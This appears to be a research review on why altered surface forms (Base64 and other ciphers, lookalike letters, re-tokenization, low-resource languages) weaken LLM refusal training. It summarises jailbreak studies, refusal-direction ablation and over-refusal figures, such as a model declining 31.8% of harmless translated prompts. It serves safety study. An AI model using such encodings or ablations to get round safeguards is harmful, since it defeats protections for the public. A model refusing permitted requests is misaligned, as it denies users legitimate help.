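# Why unusual spelling, languages and symbols get past the refusal training of language models

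## Refusal training and three explanations for its gaps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and, before release, train them to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and other harm. This is called refusal training, and it has a known weakness. An assistant that declines a harmful request in plain English will often answer the same request when the user misspells it, leaves out the punctuation, encodes it, replaces words with emoji or writes in a language that rarely appears in the training text. These changes alter the request's surface form, meaning its spelling, punctuation, script, language or encoding, without changing what the user is asking for.

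The gap varies widely between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested several openly available models on 200 harmful requests in English and on translations of them into up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, answered none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B answered at most 0.5% of either. Such a large difference between two models of similar size suggests that the gap comes from how developers train them, and that developers can reduce it.

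### Pretraining and refusal training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of unlabelled text to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. Much of this text comes from the internet, and the model can pick up biases and toxic habits along with grammar and facts. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that developers therefore add further stages to bring the model's behaviour into line with human preferences.

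The next stage is usually supervised. Developers assemble example requests with sample answers, including some harmful requests for which the sample answer is a refusal. Training then minimizes the quantity −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the request, yₜ is the piece of the sample answer at position t, and π is the probability that the model gives to that piece after the request and the pieces before it. The model thus learns to imitate the sample answer one piece at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Learning to refuse from so few examples may partly explain the gaps in refusal training, since the model could be relying on features that those examples merely happen to share.

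After imitation training, developers train the chat model on preferences. People, or another model, compare several answers to the same request, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For safety, the reward has traditionally depended on whether the chat model refused when it should have.

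OpenAI has moved away from that rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of GPT-5, in which the reward for a reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, while a polite refusal with useful alternatives can still score well. The reward now depends on the content of the reply instead of a yes-or-no judgment of the request. In principle, that should make the wording of the request matter less, but the published comparison sorts prompts by the user's intent (benign, dual-use or malicious) and does not show the effect on odd spellings or rare languages.

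Safety data, the examples that teach refusal, is tiny next to the pretraining text. Most companies keep the figures private, but the Allen Institute publishes them. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they then used 2,268,468 prompts in the supervised stage, of which 89,642 (about 4%) came from safety collections. In the preference stage, the share was 11,881 out of 200,000 (about 6%). The supervised mix also included 98,597 multilingual prompts, but those were for general chat, and the developers counted them separately from the safety prompts.

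Safety data also cover a narrow range of text. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 were in English only. Researchers had written about half of the datasets by hand, and very few drew on people's natural conversations with a model, which would include typos and missing punctuation. Only six consisted of good example conversations made for training; most were made to test models. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts, checked by one person, for a low-resource language (one with little text in the training data). It is not known how much unusual text the large companies add in private.

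### Tokens

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and converts each token to a number. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck describe in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025). The procedure starts from a list of single characters. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece, until the list reaches a chosen size. To cut up new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so a given string always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

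The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits the word *penguin* into *p* and *enguin*, but its vocabulary also contains *peng* and *uin*, which spell the same word. Seven letters have six gaps between them, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 ways to split the word. The real number is smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary, but it grows exponentially with the length of the text. The model trains only on the canonical split, the one the tokenizer produces, but can still interpret many of the others. A spelling mistake also changes the split, so a common word that is normally one token may become three or four when a letter is out of place.

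### Activations and the refusal direction

The model turns each token into a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them, which the layers of the network update one after another. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful requests mostly lie on one side of that space and those for harmless requests on the other, a simple classifier called a probe can tell them apart by taking a weighted sum of the numbers. A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output.

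In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in activation space. When they added this direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

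Later studies found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones of such directions, where a cone is all the directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from safety refusals to replies that a question lacks necessary details. The directions for these kinds differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model declined.

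*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction was enough for safety refusals in two small models, although several different directions each worked. When a model refused harmless questions because it had been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together did not capture the behaviour. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that a single direction no longer accounts for refusal in Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters. The two studies tested different models, so the difference could come from size, model family or whether the models reason before answering. The mechanism of refusal also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models on supervised examples, on examples with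 written-out reasoning and on preferences, and the examples with reasoning consistently produced a different internal mechanism.

Arditi and colleagues' subtraction does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the harmful instructions in their sample were also the ones the models refused. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. The multilingual safety study *Minionese* (2026) reports that they found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, and that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. So when a model answers a misspelled request, it may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have done so and still not refused.

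### Three explanations

Mismatched generalization is the oldest of the three explanations. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) arrived at it by reasoning from the known methods of safety training, then used it to design test requests, including encoded ones. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model acquires abilities that its refusal training never reaches, and it applies them to harmful requests as it would to any others. The explanation predicts failures on text that the model understands but the safety data don't cover well. Text that the model cannot read should do little harm because the reply will be useless, and the model should refuse harmful requests written in forms that the safety data cover well. A more capable model can be more vulnerable because it can read more kinds of text, unless its developers broaden the safety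 data to match. The explanation is hard to test because outsiders rarely see the safety data. Wei and colleagues had to infer what was missing from them, and almost any failure can be explained afterward as a gap in coverage. A fair test needs a measure of how well the model understands the altered text and some knowledge of what it was trained on.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the reply rather than the request. Their token-by-token measurements indicated that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Even a model without refusal training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so a reply that opens with an apology stays harmless. If the reply opens another way, little prevents a harmful answer. Both stages of training allow this. People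 who write sample answers don't start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse, so the supervised data contain no examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it rarely penalizes a harmful continuation. The explanation predicts that refusal training will fail whenever something makes the reply open without a refusal, however ordinary the text of the request. It doesn't explain why a typo or a rare language would do this.

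The tokenization explanation attributes the gaps to how text is split into tokens. Geh and colleagues argue that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely only around the canonical tokenization of each request, which is the only one used in training. A different split of the same characters may preserve enough meaning for the model to answer, yet fall outside the region where it learned to refuse. The explanation therefore predicts that refusal will fail when the split changes, even if the text stays the same. If the split were the only cause, rewording a request with familiar tokens should have little effect on refusal. Typing errors alone cannot test the explanation because they change both the text and the split, so experiments that re-split unaltered text are especially informative.

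### How studies count a success

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the study counts as answered. They use the term even when the "attack" is a few typing errors. Studies differ in what they count as answered, and the differences matter a lot here because unusual text can make a model worse at understanding requests as well as at refusing them.

The crudest grading method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as a successful attack, even a puzzled question from a model that didn't understand a scrambled request. Arditi and colleagues used a phrase list but added a classifier of harmful content, since phrase matching cannot show whether a reply is coherent or dangerous. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included misunderstandings such as a bath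 bomb recipe in reply to a question about a bomb. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. Geh and colleagues scored how fully each reply answered the harmful request, from 0 to 1. Some replies are hard to grade even with care, such as Winninger's example of a model that explains how to make a bomb with soap as the main ingredient.

Nearly all recent studies use another language model to grade replies. Winninger notes that changing the grading model's instructions can change its scores, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. A grading model that handles Hausa poorly may also mistake a muddled reply for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one. Neuwinger and colleagues had fluent speakers check a sample of their prompts in 11 languages. The speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They checked only prompts, so their review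 would not have revealed errors in grading the models' replies.

A model that refused everything would have a success rate of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but it declined 31.8% of the harmless ones (a figure that the doubtful "benign" labels may inflate). The plain-English rate is just as important, as a baseline. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 5.3% of the translated requests and 13% of the English originals, so the 5.3% does not show that translation weakened its refusals.

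Finally, the measured success rate depends on the number of tries. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Neuwinger and colleagues removed this randomness by having the model always pick its most likely token, and they judged one reply per prompt. With random sampling, if a single try succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Qi and colleagues point out that repeated sampling under varied settings makes a harmful reply considerably more likely. A study that allows many tries and counts the best one will therefore report a far higher rate than a study that allows one, even with the same model and requests.

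## Ciphers and encodings

An encoding rewrites text by a fixed public rule, usually so that computers can store or transmit it, while a cipher rewrites text to keep it secret. Either one can change every character of a request without changing its meaning. Researchers therefore used encoded requests as an early test of whether refusal training works outside ordinary writing, and these requests became the standard example of mismatched generalization.

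The main encoding in the original experiment was Base64, which email programs use to send attachments. It treats text as a string of binary digits, eight for each English character, cuts the string into groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 letters, digits and signs, so three English characters become four in Base64. Because the groups straddle the boundaries between characters, the same word can look different depending on where in the text it starts. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this overlap makes the conversion hard for a model that works in tokens, but the models it tested still did well. Wei and colleagues thought that large models probably learn the rule during pretraining and that safety training data probably contain nothing so unnatural.

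### The original experiment

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. They took half of the requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the rest from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The test was demanding because developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear.

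They also had GPT-4 write a larger set of requests and kept the 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude declined in plain English. They tried only their three strongest methods on this set. Two of the three drew harmful answers to between 86% and 93% of the requests, but both combined Base64 with other techniques, so those figures don't measure the effect of Base64 alone. The evidence for that comes from the smaller set of 32 requests.

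To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers encoded only the request in Base64, then only the reply, then both. The table shows how many of the 32 requests got a harmful answer.

| What was in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 11 | 12 | 1 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, and that doing both is by far the most effective. Their numbers clearly support the second claim. The first depends on a difference of one request, because GPT-4 answered three when only the request was encoded and two when only the reply was. Claude's results show the opposite. GPT-4 answered five when the encoded request came with no accompanying instruction, so a small change in the surrounding words changed the count by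 more than that difference.

Mismatched generalization does not easily explain why encoding only the request rarely worked. GPT-4 read Base64 well enough to answer a harmless question in it, yet it refused 28 of the 32 harmful requests when it could reply in plain English, so its refusal training apparently carried over to most of them. Refusals became much rarer only when the reply had to be in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the part of the reply already written influences whether the model refuses. The result fits shallow safety alignment at least as well as mismatched generalization, since a refusal in Base64 starts with none of the tokens that refusal training normally makes likely. Mismatched generalization can also explain the result if the safety data contains no encoded refusals, but then the gap in coverage lies in the replies as much as in the requests.

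### Text that a model cannot read

If the mismatched generalization explanation is right, requests that a model cannot read should rarely produce harmful answers. When both request and reply were in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer, two refusals and 29 unclear replies. It also failed a harmless control question in every Base64 version, while GPT-4 answered it correctly each time. The weaker model was safer here mainly because it didn't understand the requests.

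GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals are harder to interpret. When only the request was in Base64, it declined 17 of the 32 harmful requests, but it also could not answer the harmless control question in that form, so it may have been refusing text it could not read. A single control question is also a weak test of understanding. Claude v1.3 failed it when both request and reply were in Base64, yet gave harmful answers to 12 requests in the same form.

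Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, ran a much larger test on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The test used 300 harmful requests, each written in plain English and in six altered forms. A grading model labelled each reply harmful, safe, misunderstood or undecidable. Of the 1,500 replies to Base64 requests, two were harmful and 65.6% were misunderstandings. Of the replies to plain English requests, 22.9% were harmful, mostly because Mistral 7B complied with 91% of those requests.

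Maddula then followed the 343 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer to the plain request. When these requests were encoded in Base64, the models misunderstood 299, handled 34 safely and gave no harmful answers (the other ten replies could not be classified). A study that counted only harmful answers would have recorded this as a large improvement in safety. Mistral 7B sometimes claimed to have decoded the message but then answered a request it had made up. For example, it answered a question about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. The grading model labelled replies to encoded text as misunderstandings more often than the human checker did, so the 65.6% figure may be somewhat too high.

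Some somewhat larger open models can read Base64, and they begin to give harmful answers to requests written in it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama-3.1-8B from its Base64 test because that model could not decode the text, and dropped a letter-rotation cipher because none of its models could decode it. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 20.9% of 150 Base64 requests, and Qwen2.5-32B to 17.8%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 1.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and between 0% and 0.5% for four smaller models. Grading may explain much of the difference for Qwen2.5-14B, since the 20.9% includes every reply that scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. With either figure, the results fit the prediction that models must be able to read an encoding before it can weaken their refusals.

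### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded from the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that a model's safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag a Base64 request that it is unable to decode. Human reviewers may also struggle to judge encoded text that the model can read.

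The researchers argued that training larger models on more text will not produce parity by itself, because larger models gain abilities that their developers did not plan for. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 20 of the 32 requests in a letter-rotation cipher, but they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow such requests reliably.

Two models from one company are weak evidence for a claim about scale, especially when they differed in safety training as well as ability. Prompts based on role play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-4 was not more vulnerable in every respect. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two models. The most effective English encoding drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 72.1% of the time and from GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time, although the prompts also contained examples of unsafe replies.

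In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much ability a model loses when it works through an encoding. They tested five Claude models on harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, using 28 jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards), 19 of which used ciphers or encodings. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined user would. They calculated the loss as 1 − A/A₀, where A is the accuracy with the jailbreak and A₀ the accuracy without it.

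On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average accuracy of the small model Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of about 39%. Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of about 6%. Over all five question sets, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Much of the difference came from how well the models decoded the text. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the strongest models' accuracy.

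Methods that added more tokens caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but Zhu and colleagues found no significant relationship between the loss and the probability a language model assigned to the text. This suggests that the losses come from decoding a long string rather than from the text being unlike the training data. In a preliminary test on long tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 did biology research with tools, nine of the methods, five of them ciphers, reduced its scores by 40% on average. Morse code reduced them by 60.7%, but a letter-rotation cipher reduced them by only 1.7%.

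These results support half of the scaling prediction, that stronger models can do more with encoded text. They don't show that stronger models refuse less, because the questions were harmless and most of the jailbreaks fail against the filters on Anthropic's public models. All five models also came from one company.

It is harder for outsiders to establish whether refusals have kept pace. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found that reasoning models of the time answered many enciphered harmful requests, and that attacks succeeded less often once the text became too hard for the models to decipher. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that some newer commercial models still answered such requests with reasoning switched off, though results varied greatly between models and older ones produced only gibberish. Both studies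 were designed to find methods that work, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often a model would answer an ordinary request that someone had simply encoded.

General tests suggest that how well safeguards work depends heavily on the developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attempts to get help with high-risk misuse, while the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300. A talk on the organization's site, *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes recent improvements to effort and investment rather than model capability. The speaker described one model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model could read unusual text equally well in both cases, so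 the difference must come from what its developers chose to protect. Neither source gives separate results for encodings.

### Harmless requests in altered text

A model that refuses an encoded harmful request may have recognized the harm, or it may refuse anything that looks encoded. Telling these apart requires harmless requests encoded the same way, and the 2023 experiment had only one. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. None of the models could read Base64, so the main test replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which the models could decode 88% to 98% of the time. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

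| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Lookalikes, harmful | Lookalikes, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When the text was altered, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Its harm gap, which is what Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 82 percentage points to zero, while Qwen kept a gap of 61 points. Testing only harmful requests would have hidden this, because all four models handled those well and Llama did best.

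The researchers put the altered requests in a template stating that the text was encoded and asking the model to work with the encoding, as is usual in such tests. To measure the template's effect separately, they also put plain requests in it. Llama refused 10% of harmless plain requests without the template and 83% with it. Qwen's refusal rate barely changed, from 11% to 12%, so the unusual letters caused its extra refusals. Anyone who compares only plain requests with encoded requests in a template will mistake the template's effect for an effect of the encoding.

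A second substitute alphabet gave a different result. Llama, Qwen and Tülu read it perfectly, but Llama refused only 59% of the harmful requests and Tülu only 44%, compared with more than 90% in plain English. Mismatched generalization predicts this combination of good understanding and weaker refusal. It does not explain why the same two models refused almost all harmful requests, and many harmless ones, when they were written in the lookalike letters. Their safety data may have included attacks that used lookalike letters but not attacks that used the second alphabet, though the experiment did not test this. The study counted only refusals, so some of the other replies may have been useless or harmless.

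### Refusing to decode

A user can also ask a model to decode a message without asking it to act on the contents. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, used this task to separate two parts of safety that an attack success rate combines, which are refusing harmful instructions and avoiding harmful output whatever the instruction was. A model that decodes a question about making a bomb can report the question without giving any help, so refusing to decode it is over-refusal. But if the message contains instructions for making the bomb, the decoded text is itself harmful.

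The researchers gave five commercial models from 2024 three kinds of enciphered text, and asked only for the original text back: harmless passages, harmful questions and harmful answers. Averaged over four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless passages exactly, 46% of the harmful questions and 51% of the harmful answers. GPT-4o decoded 48%, 42% and 47%. One of the four ciphers was too hard for all five models, so these averages understate how well they decoded the other three.

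Difficulty is unlikely to explain why Claude decoded fewer harmful questions than harmless passages in Morse code. Its exact decoding fell from 95% for the harmless passages to 61% for the harmful questions, while GPT-4o scored 86% on both. Claude's overlap with the original wording fell just as steeply, which is consistent with the model often declining the whole task. With a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but its overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of those failures must have been small errors in otherwise correct text. The average drop in exact decoding, 25 percentage points, therefore includes both refusals and mistakes and is not a rate of wrong refusals.

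Claude suppressed harmful questions slightly more than harmful answers, the opposite of what Maskey and colleagues would want. GPT-4o suppressed neither much. The harmful "answers" were mostly short opening lines with little dangerous detail, so GPT-4o decoding them is weaker evidence of a safety failure than it sounds.

The same study tested several filters on GPT-4o, and the results illustrate safety-capability parity. Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, made almost no difference when it checked the enciphered input, and GPT-4o still decoded 41% of the harmful questions exactly. When Llama Guard checked the decoded reply instead, the rate of exact decoding fell to 5% and the rate of harmful answers fell from 47% to 12%. This did not affect harmless passages. The filter worked because GPT-4o had already turned the text into plain English, and it would lose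 that advantage if the reply were also in cipher. It also blocked nearly every harmful question, including those that the researchers thought the model should be free to decode. A cruder filter that rejected improbable-looking text cut GPT-4o's decoding of harmless passages in an alphabet-shifting cipher from 90% to 10%.

### The unseen safety data

Few outsiders can see the safety data of commercial models, so it is hard to tell why a model refuses or answers an encoded request. If a commercial model refuses a Base64 request today, its developers may have added encoded examples to the safety data, or its refusal training may have carried over without them. The model may be working out the plain text before it answers, or refusing everything that looks encoded. If it answers the request, its safety data may lack encoded examples, or may include them without their having worked.

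Open training pipelines remove some of this uncertainty. The developers of Tülu 3 published their training recipe and released the model at each stage, so Zhang and colleagues could track the harm gap through training. After the supervised stage, the gap was 55 percentage points in plain English and 20 points with lookalike letters. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it was 80 and 46. Refusal training therefore improved the model's behaviour on altered text about as much as on plain text, which counts against any strong version of mismatched generalization in which safety training affects only familiar writing. But the harm gap was still 34 points smaller on altered text than on plain text, compared with 35 points smaller after the supervised stage.

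The researchers compared finished models without varying how much altered text the training data contained, so they could not tell whether missing examples caused the shortfall. Testing this requires models that differ only in how much altered text they were trained on. Researchers can get such models by adding encoded prompts to the safety data or by building a synthetic test in which they control everything that refusal training covers.

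## Low-resource languages

People who write to a chatbot in Yoruba may do so because it is their language, whereas people who encode a request in Base64 usually do so deliberately. If a model's refusals are weak in Yoruba, Yoruba speakers are more likely to receive harmful replies by accident, and anyone else who wants a harmful reply needs only a translation program to exploit the weakness.

A low-resource language can have many speakers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists 47 million native speakers for Yoruba and 5.1 million for Belarusian, yet Belarusian ranks higher on a common scale of language resources. Researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, to estimate how much text in that language models were trained on.

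Languages also test mismatched generalization more finely than ciphers do. A model can usually either decode a cipher or not, but its understanding of languages declines gradually, from English to languages it can barely read. If the explanation is right, answers that are both harmful and useful should be most common somewhere in the middle of this range, in languages that the model understands but the safety data cover poorly.

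### Early findings

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of the problem. In one of the earliest, from 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. Translations into low-resource languages got past its refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues soon reported that harmful replies were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They considered both people who get a harmful reply unintentionally and those who deliberately add a jailbreak instruction.

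In 2024 Shen and colleagues found that models also follow instructions less reliably in lower-resource languages, so some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless. These early studies examined only the models' replies, which could show that a gap existed but not what caused it.

### The multilingual refusal gap

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. They counted languages that made up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource group contained Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In each language, the models received 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, translated from English with Google Translate, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the percentage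 of prompts that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Aziz and colleagues call this pattern the multilingual refusal gap. They infer that the failure is selective, because the models rarely refused harmless prompts even in the low-resource group. The grading only partly supports that inference. The judge was told to count garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals, so some of the fall from 87.9% to 43.9% probably comes from useless replies. The judge also counted some non-refusals as refusals. When the researchers checked 600 replies by hand, they disagreed with it on 45, and 32 of those were errors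 of this kind.

The averages hide large differences between languages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there were unrelated to harm. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts, while Qwen refused only 22.9%. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language. The amount of web text in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model refuses, and developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. All three models date from 2024, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B showed almost no gap in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests.

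### Recognition and action

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may not have represented the request as harmful (a failure of recognition), or may have done so and still not refused (a failure of action). The same is true of misspelled requests. Fixing a failure of recognition would require the model to learn more about the language, while fixing a failure of action might need only a small adjustment.

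Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, attribute the problem to models failing to recognize harmful prompts. They built the set of translated prompts that Aziz and colleagues later extended, and used Arditi and colleagues' subtraction method to find refusal directions in several languages. The directions were nearly parallel. Removing the English direction from Gemma-2-9B raised the share of harmful Yoruba prompts that the model answered from 57% to 87%. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well across all the languages tested.

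Since refusal seemed to work the same way in every language, Wang and colleagues looked for the fault at an earlier stage. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed two distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between them. The researchers concluded that this weak separation is a key reason translated requests get past refusal training.

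Wang and colleagues measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from prompts of the same kind and b its average distance from prompts of the other kind. A value near 1 means the clusters are far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest average in all three models, but the scores for the other languages did not track how often the models answered harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model answered 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts, which formed a compact cluster. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the weakness they describe.

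### The harmfulness score

Aziz and colleagues measured separation along a single direction, which they calculated as

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

This is Arditi and colleagues' subtraction, where a is the average activation for harmful prompts and b is the average for harmless ones, both taken at the last token of the prompt in one layer. Dividing by ‖a − b‖, the length of the difference, gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt x is s(x) = h(x) · v, where h(x) is the prompt's activation. Like a probe's output, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with the numbers in v as the weights.

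The researchers calculated v from the ten high-resource languages only. Removing v from the activations in the middle layers reduced refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

Next they scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. They measured the separation with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the models seldom refused, and well above 0.5 for all of them. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the models still often failed to refuse.

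An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the score is above 6.

| Prompts | Scores | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 of 4 |
| English, harmless | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Swahili, harmful | 4, 5, 5, 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Swahili, harmless | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 4 |

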